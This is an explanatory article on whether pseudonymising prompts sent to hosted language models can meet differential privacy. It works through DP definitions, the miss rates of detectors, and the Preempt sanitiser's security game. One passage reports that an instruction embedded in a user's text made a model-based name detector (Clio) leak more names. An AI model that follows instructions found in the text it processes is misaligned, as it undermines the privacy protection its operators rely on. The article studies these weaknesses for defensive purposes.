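# Can a pseudonymised prompt carry a differential privacy guarantee?

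## What differential privacy requires and what a pseudonymised prompt shows the provider

Pseudonymisation replaces names, numbers and other sensitive terms in a text with stand-ins that someone holding a table or a key can turn back into the originals. Medical researchers did this to patient records long before chatbots existed. It found a new use when people began pasting contracts, personnel files and doctors' letters into language models run by other companies. *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Samsung employees who exposed confidential meeting records and details of unreleased products by typing them into a hosted model. A tool on the user's own device can alter the prompt, the text that goes to the model, so that the provider receives stand-ins in place of the real names.

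Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of what it means to protect people when somebody publishes results computed from their data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 with statistical databases in mind. Its appeal is that the protection is quantified and holds whatever else the adversary knows. Several prompt tools now claim a differential privacy guarantee. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the tools do to a prompt and what the definition requires of any procedure.

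### What happens to one prompt

Suppose someone in a personnel office types this into such a tool: "Maria Keller, 47, runs the Ulm plant and has just been diagnosed with Huntington's disease. Draft a letter asking for shorter hours."

A detector first picks out the terms in this text to treat as sensitive. It is usually a named-entity recogniser, a model that finds the names of people, places and organisations, and developers often add fixed patterns for things like e-mail addresses. *A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs* (Hou, Shang and colleagues, 2025) restricts its tests to persons, locations and organisations. A detector limited to those categories would mark "Maria Keller" and "Ulm" but miss "47" and "Huntington's disease".

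Next the device replaces each marked term with a stand-in. Tools differ most at this step. Hou and colleagues either draw another entity of the same kind or have a small local model invent one, so Maria Keller might become Anna Vogt and Ulm become Kassel. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses typed placeholders (in effect PERSON_1 and PLACE_1) and gives every occurrence of a name the same placeholder, so the model can keep track of who is who. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) encrypts names and account numbers into strings of the same format, so a sixteen-digit card number becomes another sixteen-digit number. It adds random noise to quantities such as ages and salaries, because the model may have to calculate with them.

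With realistic stand-ins, the provider receives this sanitised prompt: "Anna Vogt, 47, runs the Kassel plant and has just been diagnosed with Huntington's disease. Draft a letter asking for shorter hours." The model writes a letter about Anna Vogt, and the device puts Maria Keller's name back in. Agyemang and colleagues do this by exact string match against a table that the device keeps only in memory and discards afterwards. In *PromptGraph* (2026), a similar design, the device leaves a placeholder unresolved if the model has reworded or invented it, so it never fills in a real name from an approximate match. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues need only a secret key, and they cite as an advantage that nothing sensitive is stored between sessions. However, their system does not remove the noise it adds, so if it had turned 47 into 45, the finished letter would give Keller's age as 45.

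The user's device is trusted throughout, and the provider is the adversary. Agyemang and colleagues assume the provider is curious but not malicious. It logs requests, may keep them for training or debugging, and may have to produce them under subpoena, but it does not single out one user. Encrypting the connection does not help, because the provider receives the decrypted requests. The protection also leaves out some information, including the timing and number of requests and whatever the provider knows from other sources. For example, if the provider invoices Maria's employer, it already knows the employer's name, so hiding that name in the prompt achieves nothing.

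The provider receives any term the detector misses exactly as the user typed it. Agyemang and colleagues measured how often this happens on 1,300 template-generated prompts filled with invented data. Fixed patterns alone caught every e-mail address but no personal names. After a named-entity recogniser was added, 12.3% of personal names, 25.9% of organisation names and 79.8% of employee numbers still reached the provider verbatim.

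### The definition in its original setting

Differential privacy is a property of a mechanism, meaning a procedure that involves chance and turns private data into something other people can see. In the original setting a trusted curator, say a hospital or a census office, holds the records of many people and publishes statistics about them. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, let neighbours differ by the addition of one record; other authors keep the size fixed and replace one record with another. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring databases D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

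Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come from the mechanism's own random choices. Since D and D′ can be swapped, the ratio of the two probabilities must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0.1, an output can be up to about 10% more likely under one database than under the other.

Suppose the company doctor publishes the number of employees with Huntington's disease, and Maria is the only one. The true count is 1 with her record and 0 without it. The doctor adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1, a published figure of 0.5 is equally likely in both cases. A figure of 1 or more, however large, is 2.7 times likelier if Maria's record is in the data, and that is the strongest evidence of her presence an adversary can get.

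The definition compares a world with Maria's record to one without it. It does not stop anyone from learning general facts that apply to her. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example of a study showing that smoking causes lung cancer. Such a study changes what people believe about every smoker, including those who took no part in it.

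### The local setting and randomised response

A hosted model leaves no room for the trusted curator. The party that collects the data is the provider, and the provider is the adversary. The version of the definition that fits this case is local differential privacy, in which each person's device randomises the data before sending anything. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) puts the requirement neatly: the curator's own view must be differentially private. There is no database left in which to vary one record, so the comparison runs over single inputs. For all possible inputs x and x′ and every output y,

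Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y].

Local differential privacy must hold between any two inputs, as *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (2019) notes. For this reason, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, call the local requirement much stricter than the central one. When the data is a prompt, researchers disagree about whether the input x should be the whole text, a single word or only the marked terms.

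Randomised response, the oldest local mechanism, predates the definition of differential privacy by four decades. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) recounts that Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 to give interviewees plausible deniability, because people who can deny an embarrassing answer are more willing to answer truthfully. For example, if the question is whether Maria has Huntington's disease, her device flips a coin and reports the truth on heads. On tails, it flips a second coin and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

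Maria has the disease, so the device reports "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%. For someone without it, the probability is 25%. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from a person with the disease as from a person without it, and a "no" is three times as likely from a person without it as from a person with it. The mechanism satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

A survey researcher can still learn a good deal from such answers. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, Ted works through 1,000 responses, of which 400 are "yes". About 500 people answered at random, and about 250 of those said "yes". That leaves about 150 "yes" answers among the 500 truthful ones, or 30%. The noise averages out over many responses, but someone who receives a single answer can't do this. A letter about one plant manager is closer to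 that case than to the survey.

For any other ε, the device reports the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). With k possible answers instead of two, the probability becomes e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε), and a false report is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 answers. Batan Arachchige and colleagues apply this to single characters, treating each as one of 94. By their formula, a character stays unchanged less than 3% of the time at ε = 1 and about 61% of the time at ε = 5.

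### Reading ε as guessing odds

The privacy loss of a particular output is the logarithm of how much likelier that output is under one input than under its neighbour. It has a direct reading in terms of bets. If an adversary gives certain odds that Maria is ill and then sees the output, the new odds are the old ones multiplied by e raised to the privacy loss. Ted, in *The privacy loss random variable*, describes it as the actual ε value for one specific output; the ε of the definition is the ceiling over all of them. An adversary who starts with probability p can therefore never end above

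p / (p + (1 − p)·e^−ε).

Kazan and colleagues prove that a mechanism satisfies the definition if and only if upper and lower bounds of this form hold for every starting belief. The table gives the upper bound for an adversary who begins undecided, one with a mild suspicion and one with almost none.

| ε | Odds grow by at most | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
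| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 99.96% | 99.6% |

Kazan and colleagues illustrate the first row with a workplace survey. If a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee complained, seeing results published at ε = 0.1 will keep that estimate between roughly 48% and 52%. At ε = 5, an estimate of 1% can rise above 50%. Pathiraja and Reiter report that the literature recommends values of ε below 1 and that practitioners use larger ones.

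These figures are worst cases, and a given mechanism may leak less. Randomised response on a yes/no question leaks the full amount shown in the table. For that mechanism, the column for a 50% starting belief also gives the rate of true answers. At ε = 0.1 the device reports the truth 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance, and at ε = 10 it gives a false answer about once in 22,000 times.

Some mechanisms cannot keep every output under a ceiling. If the company doctor draws noise from the familiar bell curve instead of the Laplace distribution, a few very rare outputs have an enormous privacy loss. A relaxed form of the definition makes room for them with a second parameter, δ:

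Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

As Ted explains, δ adds up the probability of the outputs that exceed the ε limit, weighting each by how far it goes over. People often take δ for the probability that the ε guarantee fails, which Kazan and colleagues call incorrect. In Ted's example, a count with bell-curve noise and ε = ln 3, the outputs over the limit have a total probability of about 5.4%, but δ is about 1.1% because most go over by little. An output that is possible under one input and impossible under the other has an infinite loss and counts in full. Ted calls it a distinguishing event, since whoever sees it knows which input was the real one. Even a small δ can allow a prompt to be disclosed in full. A device that sent Maria's prompt unaltered once in a million times, and otherwise sent a blank page, would satisfy the relaxed definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001.

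### Post-processing, composition and distance

Two rules that follow from the definition matter for prompts. The first, the post-processing rule, is that no computation on the output alone can weaken the guarantee. If Maria's device has sent one randomised "yes" at ε = ln 3, the provider can run any model on that answer, now or in ten years, and the answer will not raise a 50% suspicion that her true answer is yes above 75%. Batan Arachchige and colleagues rely on this rule when they ask the hosted model itself to repair a prompt whose characters they have scrambled. The rule holds only if the computation has no other access to the original data. Anything the provider knows about Maria from elsewhere belongs in the starting probability p.

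Under composition, privacy losses add up over repeated releases. If the device answers the same question twice with fresh coins and returns "yes" both times, the ratio is 3 × 3 = 9, the total ε is 2 ln 3, and a 50% suspicion can rise to 90%. If a small δ is allowed, sharper theorems listed by Kazan and colleagues give a bound on the total that grows more slowly over many small releases.

Metric differential privacy relaxes the local definition by letting the permitted loss grow with the distance d between two inputs:

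Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

*Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) credits the general framework to Chatzikokolakis and colleagues. Its best-known application is location. Under the definition in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012), a phone can report a noisy position that reveals the city but hides the street, because the privacy loss allowed between two places grows with the distance between them. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) shows that ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which distance is the number of records that differ, and leaves the choice of distance to the application's designer.

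Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use the metric version for ages and sums of money because they consider whether a person is young or middle-aged less sensitive than the exact age. At ε = 0.5 per year of age, an adversary who starts out equally unsure whether Maria is 47 or 48 can reach at most 62% confidence. If the choice is between 47 and 67, the limit rises to 99.995%, because twenty years at 0.5 each allow a privacy loss of 10. Their mechanism replaces the true age with a randomly chosen one, and ages closer to the true one are more likely. At this setting, it would leave 47 unchanged about one time in eight and stay within five years of it about three times in four. An ε for this kind of privacy means little without the unit of distance.

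### Why the sanitised text cannot reveal its own ε

All of these definitions concern how likely a mechanism is to produce each output from each input, which cannot be determined from a single output. The sentence about Anna Vogt of the Kassel plant might come from a table that always replaces Maria Keller with Anna Vogt. The same sanitised prompt could also come from a device that drew a name and a town at random from a directory without consulting the original ones. In that case the name and the town have a privacy loss of zero, because they were just as likely whoever the prompt was about. Calculating the loss requires the probability of the same text under another prompt that the user never typed, and that probability cannot be worked out from the text alone.

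The appearance of a text does not show whether it is protected. A truthful "yes" from Maria's device is the output of a differentially private mechanism, even though it states her diagnosis correctly. Shifting every letter of the prompt one place along the alphabet produces gibberish but protects nothing once the provider knows the method. Analysts of differential privacy assume that the adversary knows the method. Pathiraja and Reiter, for instance, model an adversary who has the full specification of the mechanism and lacks only the outcome of its random draws.

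Agyemang and colleagues write that the guarantee of placeholder redaction is exactly the detector's recall, the share of sensitive terms it finds. If it finds 95% of e-mail addresses, 5% leak. That rate is measured on a set of test prompts and may be higher or lower for the next user's prompts. An ε, by contrast, has to hold for every pair of neighbouring inputs, including pairs that no tester thought of. To check an ε, an auditor has to examine the whole procedure that turns a prompt into a sanitised prompt, and in most of these tools that procedure starts with a detector whose decisions depend on what the user wrote.

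## The case that replacing terms is not differentially private

On the strict view, a prompt tool must meet the local definition as it stands to count as differentially private. The input is the whole prompt, and any two prompts are neighbours. We can assume, in the tool's favour, that its detector marks every name and place in the letter about Maria Keller and nothing else. The device can then take the stand-ins from a fixed table, a secret random table or a fresh random draw each time.

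### Choosing the stand-in

In a fixed table, Maria Keller always becomes Anna Vogt and Tobias Brandt always becomes Jonas Weber. A provider that knows the method knows the table. If two prompts differ only in whether Keller or Brandt runs the Ulm plant, the sanitised prompt about Anna Vogt has probability 1 when the user typed Keller and 0 when the user typed Brandt. The definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0, which no ε satisfies, so the privacy loss is infinite. The relaxed definition doesn't help, because 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ requires δ to be at least 1, and at δ = 1 even a device that sends every prompt unaltered satisfies the definition.

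Keeping the table secret does help, provided the table is chosen by chance. If the device draws it at random from a directory of 10,000 names, Anna Vogt appears with probability 1/10,000 whether the letter is about Keller or Brandt, so the privacy loss from a single use of the table is zero. Format-preserving encryption comes close to this. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' system draws a secret key when a user registers, and the cipher uses that key to shuffle all strings of a given format, such as all nine-digit numbers. A provider that cannot break the cipher learns only the format from one encrypted number.

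The loss is zero for two prompts that are otherwise identical, but this no longer holds when the table is reused. Suppose the user writes one letter on Monday and another on Tuesday with the same table. Either both are about Keller, or the first is about Keller and the second about Brandt. The device can only put the right names back if different people have different stand-ins, so two letters about Keller always show the same stand-in, while letters about Keller and Brandt always show different ones. The provider can tell the two cases apart with certainty, so the loss is infinite again, although neither letter alone reveals the name. If Monday's letter is about Anna Vogt's illness and Tuesday's is about her pay dispute, the provider can link whatever the first disclosed to the second.

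Given enough text, reusing the same replacement for a name can expose the name. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017) describes this problem in the method that the UK Office for National Statistics used to link records, which replaced each name with the output of a keyed hash function. The function always turns the same name into the same code, and "Smith" is so common in Britain that an attacker could identify its code as the most frequent one without the key. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) applies this attack to medical text with realistic stand-ins, matching the frequency of each stand-in against the frequency of real names. In the realistic version of the attack, the attacker has only a public list of name frequencies. A single user's letters contain fewer names than a national register, so the attack is a greater threat to a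 company that sends all its correspondence through one table.

Some tools reuse stand-ins on purpose. The chatbot privacy control in *Disclose with Care* (2026) numbers its placeholders across the whole conversation history, and a recurring entity keeps its number.

The alternative is to draw a new stand-in each time a name occurs, which *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls fully randomised pseudonymisation. Any given sequence of stand-ins is then equally likely whether the text mentions one person five times or five people once each, so the privacy loss for the names is zero however often the user writes. But the text no longer shows which mentions refer to the same person. "Keller has asked Brandt to cover for her, and Brandt wants Keller to confirm it" might reach the provider as "Vogt has asked Weber to cover for her,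 and Roth wants Lang to confirm it." The model would then write about four people instead of two, and restoring the names afterwards cannot correct a letter based on that misunderstanding.

A compromise is to draw a new replacement table for each prompt and use it throughout that prompt. The provider can then no longer link separate prompts through the stand-ins, but it still sees how many people a text concerns and which sentences concern the same person. This reveals very little in a letter about one plant manager, but it may reveal a good deal in a forty-page case file. In a chat, follow-up messages have to use the same table as the first message.

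### The words that pass unchanged

None of these schemes changes the diagnosis. Hou and colleagues describe the output of pseudonymisation as identical to the input except where the tool replaces an entity, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave terms of a non-sensitive type unchanged. If the detector marks only names and places, the words "Huntington's disease" appear with probability 1 in the sanitised version of the original prompt, and with probability 0 in the sanitised version of a prompt in which Keller has diabetes instead. The provider can therefore always tell the two prompts apart, however the name was replaced. The table gives the privacy loss for each way of choosing stand-ins.

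| Stand-ins | Two prompts that differ only in a marked name | Two letters: one person or two people? | Two prompts that differ in an unmarked word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, known table | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Secret random table, reused | zero | infinite | infinite |
| Fresh random draw at each occurrence | zero | zero | infinite |

The last column shows that no finite ε holds for whole prompts, even if any δ below 1 is allowed. This is true even when the unmarked word is not sensitive. "Draft a letter" and "Write a letter" are as easy to tell apart as the two diagnoses, and the local definition treats both pairs alike. Someone who cares only about the names can reasonably find this too demanding, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues accordingly compare only prompts that agree in everything their tool leaves visible. But that comparison depends entirely on the detector having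 marked the right words. The tool in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions* (2024) sanitises every word independently, so its guarantee does not depend on correct detection, as the paper notes.

### Detection that depends on the name

Adomite is a real surname, one letter away from the mineral adamite. When Pham, Kairouz and colleagues gave popular language models a sentence about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, the models classified the name as a substance. A device that used such a model to detect names would replace Keller but send Adomite unchanged.

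Suppose the device draws its stand-ins at random, so there is no privacy loss between any two names it catches. If the manager is Adomite, a name the detector misses, the provider sees "Adomite" every time. If she is Keller, it sees a random name from the directory. Seeing "Anna Vogt" therefore proves to the provider that the manager is not Adomite. One missed name is enough to make the loss infinite. In the threat model of *PromptGraph*, the provider knows the public sanitisation procedure, so it can run the same detector to find out which names are missed. The attacker in *The Text Beside the Image* similarly runs its own detector on the released text to find names that the defender failed to replace. Developers use realistic stand-ins partly to hide such missed names among the replacements.

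*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve language models and two conventional tools on about 12,000 real names that lie one letter away from a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. Each name appears in five short texts that would suit either a person or a thing. Thirteen of the fourteen systems found at least 96% of 200 popular American first names, but the figures for the ambiguous names ranged from 59% to 87%. GPT-5 found 72% of the ambiguous names overall and 12% of those resembling minerals. Later model generations generally recognise more of these names. Most systems were inconsistent on at least a tenth of the ambiguous names, recognising them in some of the five texts and missing them in others. Human volunteers got only about two thirds of a sample right, which suggests that some of the ambiguity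 lies in the texts.

Prompts pose a further difficulty because they consist largely of instructions, and a detector built on a language model can take the user's instructions to the chatbot as instructions to itself. Pham and colleagues tested Clio, which Anthropic uses to summarise its users' conversations and which instructs its model to leave names out. When they added a user request to keep a certain term intact even if it looked like a typo, the share of summaries that contained the ambiguous name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%.

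### When a mask gives something away

Even a detector that never misses can leak information through the choice of what it hides. Suppose the company extends its tool to health and has it mask a list of conditions that includes Huntington's disease, HIV and schizophrenia, but not flu or a broken wrist. When the provider reads that Maria Keller's stand-in "has just been diagnosed with [CONDITION]", it can rule out every illness that is not on the list.

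Doudalis, Kotsogiannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, call this an exclusion attack. Their example is a building that tracks its occupants but must not reveal who is in the smokers' lounge. If the system reports Bob's position everywhere else and returns nothing when he is in the lounge, the missing position reveals where he is. To prevent this, they use a policy function that classifies each record as sensitive or non-sensitive. Two databases are one-sided neighbours if the second results from replacing one sensitive record of the first with any other record. The usual inequality applies only to such pairs, with the first database on the left. Whatever the mechanism outputs for a sensitive record must therefore be nearly as likely for a non-sensitive one. The reverse need not hold, so the mechanism may release some non-sensitive records exactly as they are.

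For the diagnosis, this means that the device has to mask flu some of the time. One-sided randomised response never releases a sensitive record and withholds a non-sensitive one with probability e^−ε. As *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) explains, a record's absence therefore doesn't prove that it was sensitive. At ε = 1, the device would mask flu about 37% of the time, and seeing a mask could raise the provider's odds of a listed illness against flu by a factor of at most 2.7. At ε = 0.1, it would mask flu about 90% of the time. At ε = 5, it would mask flu less than 1% of the time, and a mask would again be strong evidence of a listed illness.

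Doudalis and colleagues prove that any mechanism meeting their definition limits exclusion attacks in this way, provided the adversary knows of no correlation between the target record and the others. They call this assumption critical. It fits separate people in a database better than it fits words in one letter, which are usually related. The definition also takes the policy function as given. They have in mind policies set by law or personal choice, such as treating the records of minors or of people who have opted out as sensitive. If the policy is instead whatever a detector marks as sensitive, a missed diagnosis counts as non-sensitive and the guarantee does not cover it. If the policy is what the user wants to hide, a single miss violates the inequality, because "Huntington's disease" then appears in the output with positive probability under one input and zero probability under the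 other.

### How much detectors miss

Five tests published between June and November 2026 show how far current detectors are from that standard. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, came closest to the way people type prompts by generating 560 messages with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages and filling them with invented personal data. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared open tools, including Burkin's own, on intensive-care nursing notes and hospital discharge summaries with fictitious identities. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers.

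The other two tests rely mostly on synthetic text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested OpenAI's publicly released detection model on 32 benchmarks, including medical, legal and financial ones. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) generated records in 25 languages, ran five detectors on a sample of 1,000, and reported separate results for highly sensitive terms such as health details, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

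| Test | Text | Detector | Share of terms found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and Nowaczyk | Informal messages | spaCy, an open-source entity recogniser | names 95%, places 46% |
| | | Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model | names 78%, places 47% |
| Burkin | Nursing notes | Stanford/Penn de-identifier | 96.1% |
| | | Burkin's most thorough combination | 98.9% |
| Burkin | Discharge summaries | Stanford/Penn de-identifier | 73.8% |
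| | | Burkin's most thorough combination | 95.3% |
| Palacios and colleagues | Children's cancer notes | Stanford TiDE | 75.9% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% |
| Uppala | Synthetic medical, legal, financial text | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 82%, 81%, 49% |
| Vats and colleagues | Highly sensitive terms, 25 languages | Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector | 7% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |

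The rows are not directly comparable. Uppala counts a term as found only if the detector gets its exact boundaries, so after some misses the provider would still see only a fragment of the term. Zafar and Nowaczyk require the right type, so they would count a credit card number that Qwen labels a Social Security number as missed, even though a tool would replace it. Many of their made-up town names, such as Kellieborough, match no real town, which makes them harder to recognise than Ulm. Palacios and colleagues come closest to measuring what a provider would see, because they count a term as missed if its text is still in the output.

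For the strict argument, how much a single detector's performance varies matters more than the averages. A hospital had blanked out the identifiers in the discharge summaries, and Burkin refilled the blanks. Where the surrounding words showed what belonged there, such as a surname after "Dr.", Burkin filled the blank by rule, and elsewhere put in a first name or surname. The Stanford/Penn tool found 99.3% of the identifiers filled in by rule and 40.7% of the names put in elsewhere.

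Standard formats are easier to detect, though not for every tool. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, tested how well four detectors found Social Security numbers in 1,773 hand-annotated documents. Presidio found 97% and Google's service 93%, but Amazon's found 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. All four tools were unable to detect seven of the eleven sensitive types that the audit recorded.

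Claude Sonnet 4.6 does best in both tests that include it, but asking it to check a prompt discloses the prompt to whoever hosts the model. The relevant figures for the user in the personnel office are therefore those for software that can run locally. Burkin's combination can, with its language model on a single graphics card. It missed 10 of 889 identifiers in the nursing notes, but close to half of the passages it marked there were ordinary text. A better way of generating stand-ins does not help with terms the detector misses. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) compares several ways of generating stand-ins, all using the same OpenAI filter to detect terms. The filter found 62.7% of the terms in 100 synthetic test items, and the paper notes that this limits all the methods.

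Even these shares depend on incomplete human annotations. The language models that Palacios and colleagues tested redacted 414 identifiers that the annotators had not marked. An expert examined 49 of them and confirmed all 49 as identifiers. Many were local shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, which identifies the hospital to anyone who knows it. When the researchers named such categories in the instructions, Sonnet's misses among them fell from 61 to 13. A company could do the same for its own project names and site codes, provided someone thinks of them beforehand.

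### Counting misses in δ

If a detector finds 99% of names and the device replaces those with random stand-ins, a developer who accepts these figures might claim ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

The claim would be correct for a single name if the detector missed each name with the same 1% probability. But real detectors apply fixed rules and fixed weights, and Burkin as well as Palacios and colleagues ran nearly all their language models at temperature 0, the setting that removes almost all chance from the output. Such a detector misses Adomite in a given sentence every time and never misses Keller, so δ has to be practically 1 for that pair of names. If a detector always catches 990 of 1,000 names and always misses the other 10, its average miss rate is 1%, but those ten people have no protection.

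If the detector did involve chance, δ would have to be at least as large as its miss rate for the worst name in the worst sentence, so a tester would need to know the miss rate for every possible name. A letter with ten names would need a larger δ, because if each name had an independent 1% chance of being missed, the chance that at least one got through would be almost 10%. To support δ = 0.000001 for even one name in one kind of sentence, a tester would need about three million independent trials without a miss.

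An average miss rate does support a weaker kind of statement. In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) studied the related problem of training language models on text that contains secrets. They compare the real text with a version in which a mask replaces the secret. Perfect masking makes the two indistinguishable, at ε = 0 and δ = 0, but they note that it satisfies no meaningful differential privacy guarantee, because it hides the content of a secret but not its existence. When the masking is imperfect, a secret that the detector catches has ε = 0, and a secret that it misses has the full ε of whatever protection is applied afterwards. In training, a differentially private algorithm can provide that protection by adding noise. A prompt tool applies no protection after the detector, so a missed term reaches the provider unchanged.

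Zhao and colleagues also prove a Bayesian version, in which the secret is a random draw from a known population and the detector misses a share γ of that population. Both ε and δ shrink roughly in proportion to γ. For a prompt tool with no further protection, their formula gives ε = 0 and δ = γ. A developer whose detector has a 1% miss rate could truthfully claim δ = 0.01 for a name drawn at random from the population on which the detector was measured. This guarantee would not apply to a company whose staff have different names, or to a particular employee called Adomite.

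## The case for a guarantee limited to the replaced terms

Under the strict view, a guarantee must cover every pair of prompts, which no tool that changes only names and numbers can achieve. A more modest guarantee is that the provider cannot tell apart two prompts that differ only in the terms the tool replaces. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues have developed this position most fully. Their system, Preempt, which they presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, encrypts some sensitive terms and adds noise to others. They describe it as the first prompt sanitiser with formal privacy guarantees.

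### A game with permitted leakage

In their definition, a prompt sanitiser consists of four procedures. Setup generates a secret key. A type annotator, the detector under another name, labels each term in the prompt as a name, an age, a salary and so on, or as not sensitive. The labels depend on context, because "53" can be an age in one sentence and a house number in the next. The sanitising procedure takes the key and the labelled prompt and produces the text for the provider. Each replacement must have the same type as the original, so a name becomes another name and an age another age. The last procedure takes the key and the model's answer and restores the original terms as far as it can.

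The privacy guarantee takes the form of a game, as is usual in cryptography. The device draws a key and secretly flips a coin. The adversary writes any two prompts it likes and hands both over. The device sanitises them and returns one, chosen by the coin, and the adversary guesses which it was. Its advantage is

Adv = 2 · Pr[the guess is right] − 1,

which is 0 for someone who guesses blindly and 1 for someone who is always right.

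Without a further rule, the adversary would win every time by submitting one prompt about Huntington's disease and one about diabetes. To prevent this, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add a leakage function, which specifies what the sanitised version of each prompt may reveal. The adversary must submit two prompts with the same leakage. For a tool that blacks out sensitive terms, the leakage of "My age is 26" is "My age is [ ]", and no sanitiser of this kind can leak less. A tool that encrypts the terms may also leak their length.

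If the annotator marks only the name and the age in the letter about Maria Keller, the adversary may pair that letter with one about Tobias Brandt, 52, who also runs the Ulm plant and also has Huntington's disease. The rest of the prompt must stay the same, so the adversary may not change the disease to diabetes, or even "Draft a letter" to "Write a letter".

Cryptographers have long accepted that a scheme may have to reveal something to be useful, and that a good definition then states exactly what. Order-preserving encryption, for example, keeps encrypted numbers in their original order so that a database can sort them, and the adversary in its security game may only submit pairs of sequences with the same order. This method is hard to fault, even on the strict view, but a sanitised prompt reveals most of the original.

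The leakage also has to include which terms repeat, but the proof in the full version by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (April 2025) leaves this out. It treats two prompts as equivalent if their terms have the same types in the same places, so a text that mentions Keller twice is equivalent to one that mentions Keller and then Brandt. Preempt encrypts every name with the same key, so the stand-in repeats only in the first text, and the adversary can tell the two apart and win every time. An earlier draft had a leakage function with a memory, which could have covered repeats from one prompt to the next, but the published game has none.

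### Encryption for names and account numbers

Preempt sorts sensitive terms by how the model's answer depends on them. For names, passport numbers, phone numbers and bank accounts, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the answer depends only on their format. Preempt replaces these using format-preserving encryption, the keyed shuffle described earlier, which might turn the social security number 055-46-6168 into 569-83-4469.

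Names need an extra step, because a cipher of this kind works on strings of digits or letters and would turn Keller into nonsense. In their tests, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used lists of 1,000 European first names and 1,000 surnames. If Maria is number 412 and Keller number 87, Maria Keller becomes 412087. The cipher turns this into another six-digit number, say 903655, and the provider sees first name 903 with surname 655. A name that is not on its list replaces the last entry. To recover that name, the device needs the amended list as well as the key. The researchers nevertheless present the ability to recover terms with only the key as one of the system's main advantages over a lookup table.

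If the model's letter mentions a person who was not in the prompt, the device will "decrypt" that name too when it restores the others, and put an arbitrary name in its place. The user can prevent this by giving the device the original prompt again, so that it restores only terms that occurred there.

The guarantee for encrypted terms is computational, meaning that it holds against an adversary with realistic computing power. Differential privacy sets no limit on the adversary's computing power. Suppose a prompt contains ten sixteen-digit card numbers, and the device encrypts them with a 128-bit key. There are about 2^531 ways to fill the ten places, but each key turns a given set of card numbers into only one result, so the 2^128 keys can produce at most 2^128 results. A provider with unlimited computing power could try every key on two candidate prompts, and almost certainly only the real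 one would produce the text it received. Because that text is possible under one prompt and, in all likelihood, impossible under the other, the privacy loss is infinite. Nobody can carry out this search in practice, and most users would be content with a computational guarantee.

A weakness in the cipher can matter later, however, because the provider may keep the sanitised prompts. Noise gives more lasting protection, since no future computation can remove it. Cipher weakness is a real concern for Preempt, in which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used a software library that implements a cipher called FF3. The US standards agency NIST approved FF3 in March 2016, along with another cipher called FF1. A draft revision of NIST's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2019) replaced FF3 with an amended version, FF3-1, because of potential weaknesses when the set of possible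 values is small. The second draft (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025) dropped FF3 altogether and raised the minimum number of possible values for FF1.

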